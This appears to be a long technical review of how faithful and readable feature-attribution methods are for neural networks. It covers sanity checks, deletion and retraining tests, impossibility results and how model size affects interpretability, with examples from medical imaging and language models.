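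Small filters matter because a patch with few pixels needs few filters to reproduce it. Nie and colleagues also tried a network whose units each connect to the whole image. Even with 70,000 units, this network reproduced the image less well than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

In a trained network, the copy is only partial. The first layer mostly detects edges, so uniform patches drop out, and later layers remove more of the background. This leaves a clean outline of the object, which looks like an explanation. The researchers compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The gradient maps differed far more between classes than those from guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a panda photograph imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby (a fur hat). The gradient map changed a great deal, but the other two barely changed.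 A radiologist who got the same map for pneumonia and pneumothorax could not learn from it why the network favoured one of them.

### Is the randomisation test itself sound?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They replaced the highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below those three.

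Part of the discrepancy comes from how the test measures similarity. The usual measure, SSIM (structural similarity), compares the patterns in matching patches of two maps and is close to zero when they are unrelated. The test counts low similarity as sensitivity to the weights, so a method that drew random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, and this noise improves their score too.

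Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no top layer can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network and found that its 1,000 class scores still correlated with the originals, so faithful maps should have stayed similar.

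Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the weights above them are random, the paper's formula gives the less active group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test is suitable only as a pass-or-fail check. Guided backpropagation does poorly even on that check, because its maps barely changed when no learned layers remained, as the theory of Nie and colleagues predicts. It may do well in the blurring test because most photographs have one main object, and an outline of that object marks pixels that matter for almost any class.

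### Deletion tests and unnatural images

The blurring experiment is a deletion test. Researchers remove an image's pixels or patches in order of attribution, highest first, and record the class score after each removal. A faster fall in the class score counts as evidence that the attributions are faithful. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the parts with the highest attributions first.

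These tests share occlusion's problem with unnatural images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But a new network, trained on photographs with the same kind of damage, reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, and the first network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

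The researchers therefore proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the result. If the map marked the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. To show why retraining helps, they made an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and ranked those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

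Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They trained five networks for each combination, 1,350 in all. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't beat random removal either. Two other versions of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the gradients before averaging them over the noisy copies, and the other takes their variance.

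These results don't show that a gradient map is less faithful than a random one, because the retrained network is a different network and can learn to use different evidence. Suppose a classifier relies on the left lung of patients who have pneumonia in both. A faithful map marks the left lung, but if the test removes that lung, the new network can learn from the right one, and accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that inputs can be redundant. Neighbouring pixels are also largely redundant, so a network may be able to fill in scattered holes more easily than one large hole. The two successful variants tended to remove whole objects. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in this test and in ROAD, an alternative that fills the holes more naturally. The 2018 ranking is therefore a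 weak basis for choosing a method today.

### A breast MRI study with four ways of deleting

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how the deletion method affects the result. Their vision transformer sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared seven explanation methods on 116 test scans, removing patches in four ways. Three replace the patch with a single brightness value, and the fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's computation.

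The table gives the average confidence during deletion, so lower is better. Gradient attention rollout, one of the two best methods, combines the attention weights of all layers with the gradient of the class score.

| Replacement for deleted patches | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
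| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The order of the two best methods depends on the replacement, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row, so the swap may be chance. The comparison with random deletion is more informative. With attention masking, the two best methods beat random deletion by 0.176. With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, about the same as random deletion, so a test using only black patches would have suggested that none of the maps were much use. The "black" value lay far outside the brightness range of the scans, so the network was probably responding more to the strange patches than to the loss of what they covered.

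Averaging each method's maps over the three classes changed the ranking even more. Poolpol and colleagues did this to compare them fairly with methods that use only attention weights and so produce the same map for every class. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first to last, though still ahead of random deletion. The classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans, and it is uncertain whether the rankings would hold for a more accurate classifier.

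### What a score cannot tell the user

Deletion tests evaluate a method over many images. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from the score of one feature, in particular whether a slightly higher value of that feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Scores from methods that are complete and linear do not, in general, reflect what the network computes. Linearity here means that if a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also covers expected gradients, because they define integrated gradients to allow many baselines.

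Four networks, each with a single input, are enough to show the problem. The input x is a laboratory value, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 1. Each network's output is linear between the points in the table and keeps the same slope past 1.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Effect of raising x slightly | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | output rises | 1 |
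| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | output falls | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | no effect | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | output rises | 0 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output for the patient minus the output for the baseline. Networks A, B and C therefore all get an attribution of 1, although they respond to a higher value of the feature in three different ways. Network D behaves exactly like A near the patient but gets 0, because the two differ at the baseline. Linearity extends the problem to networks with many features, because the function of any one feature can differ in the same ways.

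The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible networks include some that behave in any chosen way near the patient and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. The theorem states that:

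specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity have their medical meanings here, but each is the rate for the worst possible network. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based only on the scores can guarantee that both exceed 0.5.

The scores may be more reliable for real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets. However, the image experiments changed one pixel at a time, and clinicians are unlikely to ask about single pixels.

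The theorem is consistent with the completeness of integrated gradients. The score of 1 for network B is the correct difference in output between patient and baseline, but a user would be wrong to read it as a prediction about small changes. The plain gradient reliably predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, and for linear models all the common methods do.

For larger changes, the user can run the network repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a 10-pixel watermark on an X-ray and a network whose output can't change faster than its input. With about 20,000 forward passes, a user can detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which changing those pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. At a hundredth of a second per pass, that takes over three minutes. A narrower question can take far less time, such as whether a metal token affects one patient's pneumonia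 score, because a developer can paint over the token in a few plausible ways and run the network again.

### Informative or merely conspicuous?

Researchers often cite a highlighted watermark as evidence that a network relied on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this inference by training convolutional networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent logo added. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the logo, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no logos.

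The networks trained on confounded data used the logo. Their AUC was 0.92 on confounded images but fell to 0.79 when the test images had balanced logos. Networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both balanced and confounded images. A faithful method should therefore give the logo much more weight in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

The network's training data barely affected how much attribution the logo received. The researchers divided the average absolute attribution in the logo's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for images without the logo and about 2 for images with it. The result held for all three kinds of network and all five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (a sampling method similar to expected gradients) and two versions of LRP. The presence of the logo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the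 ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained 2% to 3%. A simple edge filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

Next, the researchers inverted the colour coding so that low numbers stood for bright pixels and high numbers for dark ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the newly trained networks were about as accurate as before. But the logo now lowered the ratio with GradientSHAP and epsilon-LRP, while still raising it with deconvolution and alpha-beta LRP. Epsilon-LRP is nearly the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network, so it tends to give larger scores to pixels stored as larger numbers.

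A logo can affect a network's output even if it carries no information about the animal. The AUC of networks trained without logos fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on images with balanced logos, so the logo must have affected their output, and a faithful map could mark it. A network trained on balanced data might also use the logo's pixels to subtract its brightness from the fur underneath. Still, it is hard to explain why the maps of confounded and balanced networks were so similar if such maps show what a network relies on.

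Clark and colleagues used one type of network and default settings, and did not test plain gradients or class activation maps. Their results therefore do not undermine the finding of Zech and colleagues, who used class activation maps to find the metal token. But a bright token on an integrated-gradients map would be weak evidence that a network uses the token as a shortcut, because the map might look much the same for a network that ignores the token.

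### Where LRP departs from leave-one-out

You et al. compared LRP with leave-one-out, which occludes one token at a time, in BERT on single-sentence film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They also ran removal tests, which compare removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first. A larger gap between the two results is better.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
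|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP matches leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on single sentences. You et al. attribute the gap mainly to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses the slope of the attention weights at their current values. That slope can be a poor predictor of what happens when a token is removed entirely. On full reviews, the two methods agree with leave-one-out about equally, and neither agrees closely.

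In the removal tests, however, AttnLRP comes first on single sentences, and on full reviews both versions of LRP have more than twice the gap of leave-one-out. A long review may express the same opinion many times, so removing any one word changes little. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful.

AttnLRP's scores also depend on the order of multiplication in trained networks. Two small attention networks for handwritten digits share their weights and compute the same function, but multiply the same three matrices in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave identical scores for both networks.

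### Does disagreement mean that one method is wrong?

Methods often disagree because they answer different questions. The small network from the earlier sections, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), gets four different attributions at the input (1, 0.5) with a baseline of zeros:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? |
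| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | How much does the output fall if only this input becomes 0? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | How much does this input add as both rise together from 0? |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 | How much does this input add on average, over both orders? |

All four results are correct. A doctor might suspect a software error if one method marked the second input as irrelevant and another attributed a third of the output to it, but there is no error. Voting among the methods or averaging their maps would produce a number that would not answer any of the four questions.

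Disagreement reveals an error when two calculations are supposed to give the same quantity. If expected gradients and KernelSHAP are used to estimate the same Shapley values but differ by more than sampling error, at least one estimate is wrong. Likewise, the two AttnLRP results for the same function can't both be right if the scores are meant to depend only on that function.

Two attribution methods can agree and still both misrepresent what the network computes. They may agree because they are almost the same calculation, like epsilon-LRP and gradient times input, or because both pick up the same edges and bright areas. A better check is to state what an attribution score is supposed to predict, such as a fall in the network's pneumonia score when the lower left lung is hidden, and then test it on the network.

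Even a faithful method can rank features differently after a hospital retrains its network. Suppose two blood markers of inflammation rise and fall together. One network may rely mainly on the first marker and an equally accurate one on the second. A faithful ranking must then reverse the order of the markers, so it can't be stable from one network to the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features). One solution is to leave the two markers tied.

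Another approach is to score correlated features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on a very simple function if it contains one group of correlated features, and that group scores can avoid the problem. Neighbouring pixels in a radiograph are strongly correlated, so one score for a whole region of the lung may be more faithful than thousands of separate pixel scores.

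## Do attributions become harder to read as models, training sets and inputs grow?

Larger inputs and longer lists of patients give the reader more to read. A larger network does not produce a larger map, so it could make the map harder to read only by changing the pattern of the scores, which may become more scattered or fall on regions that mean little to a human expert.

### Depth and scattered gradients

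Smilkov and colleagues suspected that rapidly fluctuating derivatives make gradient maps noisy. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) worked out how this fluctuation depends on depth. Their simplest test network takes one number and returns one number, and has random weights and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from each input to the next, but with 24 layers, its values at neighboring inputs were almost unrelated.

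The reason is that a route through the network adds to the gradient only if every ReLU along it is active. Suppose each layer has N units, of which half are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Through L layers, (N/2)ᴸ routes are then active for one input and (N/4)ᴸ for both. The weights are random and average zero, so only the shared routes make the two gradients similar. Their correlation is:

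(N/4)ᴸ / (N/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

Skip connections slow this decline to a quarter per layer instead of a half. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread, slows it much further, to roughly 1/√L. These formulas give the following correlations:

| Layers | Plain network, 1/2ᴸ | Skip connections, (3/4)ᴸ | Skip connections and batch normalisation, about 1/√L |
|---|---|---|---|
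| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.1 |

Most current vision networks and transformers have skip connections and some form of normalisation, so the last column is the most relevant. It suggests that making a modern network four times deeper halves the correlation between gradients, a much milder effect than "shattered" implies. Scaling down what each layer adds to the signal also helps keep gradients correlated. With a factor of 0.1, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 at 100 layers.

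The theory describes networks before training, and the researchers expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The theory also compares gradients between different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels of one image. For a doctor, the most direct consequence would be that two nearly identical radiographs of the same patient could get noticeably different attribution maps.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues objected that nobody had rigorously tested whether fluctuating gradients cause the noise in these maps. They proposed that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, which pass through the ReLUs and so receive a gradient during backpropagation. To test this, they covered the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random pixels. The trained network was about as accurate as before,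 but its gradient maps still gave nonzero scores to the covered corner.

Such maps are faithful to a network that has not learned to ignore the patch completely, so Kim and colleagues' description of them as untruthful is debatable.

They also hid parts of the network's intermediate activations for 100 photographs. Hiding activations for the object reduced the correct class's lead far more than hiding activations for the background. However, they judged by eye that the network passed on object and background features about equally often. In a larger network, the background noise in the gradient was faint near the output and grew as they traced the gradient back through more layers.

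The two accounts differ on what averaging can fix. If the noise comes from rapid fluctuations, SmoothGrad should remove most of it. If a background feature affects the class score in the same way in every noisy copy, it will remain in the averaged map, and removing it requires a different network or a backward pass that discards weak signals. Both accounts give reasons to expect noisier maps from deeper networks, but neither paper tested whether people find those maps harder to read. The argument applies mainly to pixel-level maps. Grad-CAM avoids most of the backward pass because it stops at a late layer.

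### More accurate networks and human importance maps

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the gradient maps of 84 vision networks with maps of what people consider important. The human maps came mostly from ClickMe, an online game in which a player uncovers parts of a photograph until a neural network recognises the object. A pixel's importance is the probability that players select it. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between each network's map and the human map, then divided it by the correlation between two halves of the group of players (0.66). A score of 100% therefore means that a network's map matches the human map as closely as the maps from the two halves match each other.

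CheXNet's design, DenseNet-121, had the highest score, 38%. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was the most accurate of the 84, classifying 85.8% of the test photographs correctly, but its maps scored only 22%. Before the division by 0.66, the two correlations were about 0.25 and 0.15, so even the best match was weak. Players mostly chose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks gave more weight to the surroundings. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched individual human maps better than a control that used the average human map for every photograph.

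Alignment began to fall with accuracy only among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121. BagNet-33, which was right for only 63% of the photographs, had the same 22% alignment as ConvNeXt. Fel and colleagues suggest that the newest networks may have gained some of their accuracy by exploiting shortcuts in the dataset. They also consider whether these networks use valid features that people do not.

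The researchers then showed that the decline is avoidable, so high accuracy does not require maps that people find strange. Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for differences between the network's gradient map and the human map. It compares the maps at several levels of detail, so a network can be penalised both for choosing the wrong region and for missing finer structure within the right one. The method raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%, with no change to its architecture. Two convolutional networks also improved on both measures, while a third gained alignment but almost no accuracy.

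The harmonizer trains networks on almost the same quantity that the test measures, so we should expect a large gain in alignment. The networks also became better aligned with a second set of human maps, from a game in which both players were people, and this gain is more informative.

### Do raw gradients explain the decline?

Fel and colleagues used plain gradients for all 84 networks because the method works for every architecture and needs no tuning. But human maps are smooth and gradient maps are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even if the underlying patterns agree. Suppose one network's map had the same underlying pattern as DenseNet-121's, plus independent noise with twice that pattern's variance. An ordinary correlation would fall by a factor of √3, enough to reduce 38% to 22%. The difference between DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt could therefore come from noisier gradients rather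 than from the networks using different parts of the image.

Architecture could have a similar effect, since ConvNeXt and vision transformers cut the image into separate blocks at the first layer, which may leave a grid pattern in the gradients. Some methods also fail on a new architecture regardless of its size, as Grad-CAM did on a vision transformer for chest radiographs. A better comparison would repeat the test with several attribution methods, including occlusion, and smooth all maps to the same resolution.

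One of the experiments does not use gradients. The researchers showed 199 people photographs in which only part of the important region was visible, with noise everywhere else. Participants had 550 milliseconds to see each picture and decide whether it contained an animal. The 84 networks did the same task, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the region became visible. More accurate networks again tended to be less like people, and the harmonised transformer moved closer to people even though it was not trained to do so on this task. Gradient noise therefore can't explain the whole result. However, these pictures were unlike the photographs used to train the networks, which may have affected some networks more than others.

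The 84 networks also differed in size, architecture and training data all at once. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) kept size constant by using 30,000 convolutional networks with 4,970 parameters each, which differed only in training settings such as weight initialisation. It measured how much changing a setting altered the predictions and the maps from gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Predictions influenced the maps less in the most accurate networks than in less accurate ones.

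Karimi and colleagues regard this as a fault, since they want a training setting to affect the map only through the prediction. But if two networks rely on different evidence, faithful maps should differ even when the predictions agree. The result suggests that accuracy can affect attributions even when size stays the same, but it comes from tiny networks and doesn't measure how easily people read the maps.

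### Human studies of scale

Two large experiments asked people to interpret different kinds of vision models. Both studied features inside the network, not maps that attribute a prediction to the input. Their results are only indirect evidence on whether attributions become harder to read with scale, because a doctor might understand which parts of an image a prediction depended on without understanding the network's internal units, or the reverse.

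Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. For each of 767 units, participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that barely did, then judged which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. With synthetic images designed to activate a unit, scores declined as the models became more accurate. More training data did not help either, but that comparison is less clean because the training task also changed. Some models were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others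 on 400 million captioned images.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) identified a flaw in this test. When the images that strongly activated a unit were replaced with uninformative ones, participants should have been reduced to guessing. They still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could often work out the answer from what the unit did not respond to. ResNet-50 had scored slightly higher than the transformer in the original study (83% against 80%), but the transformer shows the larger improvement over these new baselines.

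Their own experiment removed the choice between two images. It used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into features that each tend to respond to one thing. Participants studied images and heatmaps showing where a feature was active, then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 participants about six vision transformers. Four were foundation models, which learn from very large image collections without the usual category labels, and two had learned from labelled photographs. In the clicking test, where chance is 50, the scores were:

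| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled photographs | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86.0 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, which is in the same size class. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance in classification, segmentation or grouping the parts of an object. With only six models, the study could reliably detect only a very strong relationship. Every correlation for classification and segmentation was negative, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a moderate decline in scores as performance improves. ViT-S and ViT-B are the only pair that differs mainly in size, and the larger model, ViT-B, was easier to interpret.

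The best predictor of interpretability was how concentrated a feature's activity was. Features active in one small area were easier to locate and describe than features spread over much of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored higher than DINOv2. Networks that relied on the same image regions as people were not significantly easier to interpret, which is a reason not to treat the alignment scores in the comparison of 84 networks as a measure of readability.

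Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest score in the clicking test. A survey that asks doctors whether they understand a map could be misleading for the same reason.

The readability of attribution maps may depend more on the difficulty of the task than on the size of the network. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that attribution maps were enough for users to identify biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones.

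### Larger language models

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024), language models had to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. In one task, the examples turned "aa" into "aaaa" and "hh" into "hhhh", which could mean either adding two letters or doubling their number. Only one example, which turned "vvv" into "vvvvv", showed that the rule was to add two. A good attribution method should give that example one of the two highest scores.

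The researchers tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and examined only correct answers. Gradient-based methods tended to find the decisive example less often in the larger models. Asking the model which example was most informative worked better in larger models but was reliable only on some tasks. The simplest gradient method, which adds up the absolute derivatives for each token, usually beat gradient times input and integrated gradients. Removing examples one at a time worked best overall but required a new forward pass for each example.

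Ye and colleagues found that gradient methods worked less well on larger models but still worked well on longer prompts. They tested prompt length on the smallest model, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 50 and 100. The chance of picking the decisive example with two random guesses fell from 20% to 2%, but the gradient methods stayed about as accurate or improved. Asking the model to identify the decisive example became less reliable.

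The test assumes that the model needed the decisive example, but it often did not. In one task, when the rule was the one the smallest model favoured by default, that model still answered 98% of the questions correctly without the example. In such cases, a faithful method might rightly give the decisive example a low score. If models of different sizes favour different rules, this could explain part of the apparent effect of size. The study also measured whether software found the right example, not whether a person could make sense of the scores.

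Tan and colleagues saw a more favourable pattern when they compared wrong tokens with correct alternatives. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, but the model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote a comma. Its attribution map did not show the word "commas" counting against that choice. In the model with 4 billion parameters, the same word clearly counted against the comma, as a reader would expect. Across the cases where the smaller model failed to follow instructions, the instructions generally counted more strongly against the wrong token in larger models.

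The researchers selected cases in which the smallest model had failed, so larger models were likely to look better. In the cases that larger models also got wrong, the attributions barely changed with size. Still, the comparison is evidence against a general rule that larger models have attributions that are harder to understand. A larger model's attributions can be easier to understand when it uses the relevant instruction and a smaller model ignores it.

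Whether attribution maps explained a failure depended more on the type of task than on the length of the prompt. The maps showed a recognisable cause for most of the usable failures in an agent benchmark with prompts averaging 12,374 tokens. Many failures in mathematics remained unexplained, though those prompts averaged only 116 tokens. In one, a model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰ after "1.4" and chose the wrong digit. A map can mark the numbers in the question, but not the calculation, where the error arose.

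### More training data

Few experiments vary only the amount of training data and then test how well people read the attributions. Most comparisons also change something else. Zimmermann and colleagues changed the training task, and the foundation models in the study by Colin and colleagues differ from the other two in both data and objective.

In *Efficient Deep Network Architectures for Fast Chest X-Ray Tuberculosis Screening and Visualization*, Pasa, Golkov and colleagues (2019) report that one patient's gradient map looked cleaner after they trained their network on a larger combined dataset, with radiographs of 1,104 patients from Maryland, Shenzhen and Belarus. Combining the data brought in different populations and equipment as well as more images, so size may not be the only reason for the change, and one map is too little evidence for a trend.

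The study by Tan and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of a larger training set. They followed one language model with 7 billion parameters through its training, collected failures from an early stage, and explained the same choices again at later stages. As the model saw more examples, its attributions shifted away from the wrong tokens, with the largest change between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The architecture stayed the same, so further training must have caused the shift. But more steps are not the same as a larger dataset, and nobody tested whether readers found the later maps easier to read.

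Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used a transformer's attention weights to infer which genes regulate which others. Using 1,000 cells instead of 200 to extract the weights from trained models made the strongest inferred links match a reference database less well in all nine runs. This does not show that attributions become harder to read as training sets grow, because the extra cells were not training data and attention weights are not attributions of an output to its inputs.

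The decline also depends on the measure. When Kendiukhov scored the ranking of all gene pairs instead of only the strongest links, the AUC rose from 0.86 with 200 cells to 0.93 with 3,000. The reference database contained only 51 known links among about 3.7 million possible pairs, so there were very few correct links for the shorter list to include. Larger samples also contained more cell types, and pooling different types can dilute a pattern that occurs in only one. In a separate dataset, analysing similar cells together improved the recovery of known links by up to 1.85 times.

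A direct test in radiology would be to train the same network on, say, 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 radiographs drawn at random from the same hospitals. Radiologists would then try to predict the network's errors from its attribution maps, without knowing which version had produced them. Each version would need to be trained several times, because maps can differ between equally accurate networks.

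### Larger inputs and limited reading time

A digital pathology slide can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, or 10 billion pixels. That is too large for a network to process at once, so software typically cuts the slide into patches. One network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a second, much smaller network combines these lists into a diagnosis. A slide of this size yields about 150,000 patches of 256 by 256 pixels, and perhaps half of them show tissue.

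Once the software has made the prediction, scoring all the patches takes little extra computation. The lists of numbers already exist, so a single backward pass through the small network gives every patch a score. Even integrated gradients with 50 steps repeats only the small network's part of the computation.

The pathologist's work doesn't shrink in the same way. On a screen 2,000 pixels wide, the whole slide appears at one fiftieth of its full width, and each patch covers about 5 by 5 screen pixels. The overview can show that a region is red, but the pathologist must zoom in to see its cells. If 1% of the 75,000 tissue patches are strongly coloured, looking at each of those 750 patches for three seconds takes almost 40 minutes. The same number of patches would take far less time to check if they formed one compact region than if they were scattered over the slide.

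Long texts have the same problem. At the usual estimate of three words for every four tokens, the average agent prompt in the study by Tan and colleagues would contain roughly 9,000 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute takes over half an hour, while one backward pass scores every token in far less time. Colouring the tokens by score can direct the reader to a few passages. In tests across these failures, masking an average of only about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from making its error. But a reader may be unable to interpret a word such as "not" without the sentences around it.

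Attribution graphs show more of the computation, which makes them harder to read. Each node is one token's state at one layer, and each connection shows how much relevance passes between two nodes. A 12,374-token prompt in a 36-layer model produces about 445,000 nodes and more than 2.5 billion possible connections. Tan and colleagues therefore removed weak connections and any node with a relevance below 0.01, then examined the remaining graphs by hand.

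In one such case, the model wrote "First" when it should have opened a double angle bracket. The input map showed evidence for both choices but didn't make clear why the model chose the wrong one. In the graph, the bracket's relevance jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16, but later layers added more support for "First". This may help a developer who knows what the layers do, but it would be a poor explanation for a doctor with a few minutes to decide on a treatment.

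Removing small values also risks hiding a large combined effect. A thousand nodes with a relevance of 0.005 each would all disappear, although together they could add up to 5, close to the whole difference of 5.25 between the two tokens' scores in this example.

Reading time grows with the number of cases, even when each image is small. Suppose a hospital takes 500 radiographs a day and wants gradient maps for 14 findings on each. At a hundredth of a second per forward pass, computing all 7,000 maps takes about two and a half minutes. If a radiologist looked at each map for ten seconds, reading them would take more than 19 hours. Hospitals can show maps only for flagged findings, but a developer who wants to check a whole training set can't rely on that filter, since an unexpected shortcut may affect cases that nobody flagged.

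### Grouping maps across a dataset

Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups similar maps so that a developer has fewer to read. The developer first computes a map for every image of a class, using LRP or another attribution method, and shrinks the maps to a common size. The software then links each map to the ones most similar to it and sorts the maps into groups with many links within each group and few between groups. The developer examines only a few examples from each group.

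The word "spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links. If W contains the similarity of each pair of maps, and D is a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others, the matrix is:

L = D − W

The number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of completely separate groups. Suppose there are maps for four radiographs, two highlighting the lungs and two highlighting a metal token in the corner. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If one lung map and one token map instead have a similarity of 0.1, the eigenvalues become approximately 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large gap between the second and third eigenvalues still indicates two groups.

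Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier that appeared to recognise horses well. One group of maps highlighted the lower left corner, where many of the horse photographs had a source tag. The classifier had learned to use the tag as evidence for a horse. Someone looking at a few randomly chosen maps might have missed this, and averaging all the maps would have mixed the tag with the other patterns.

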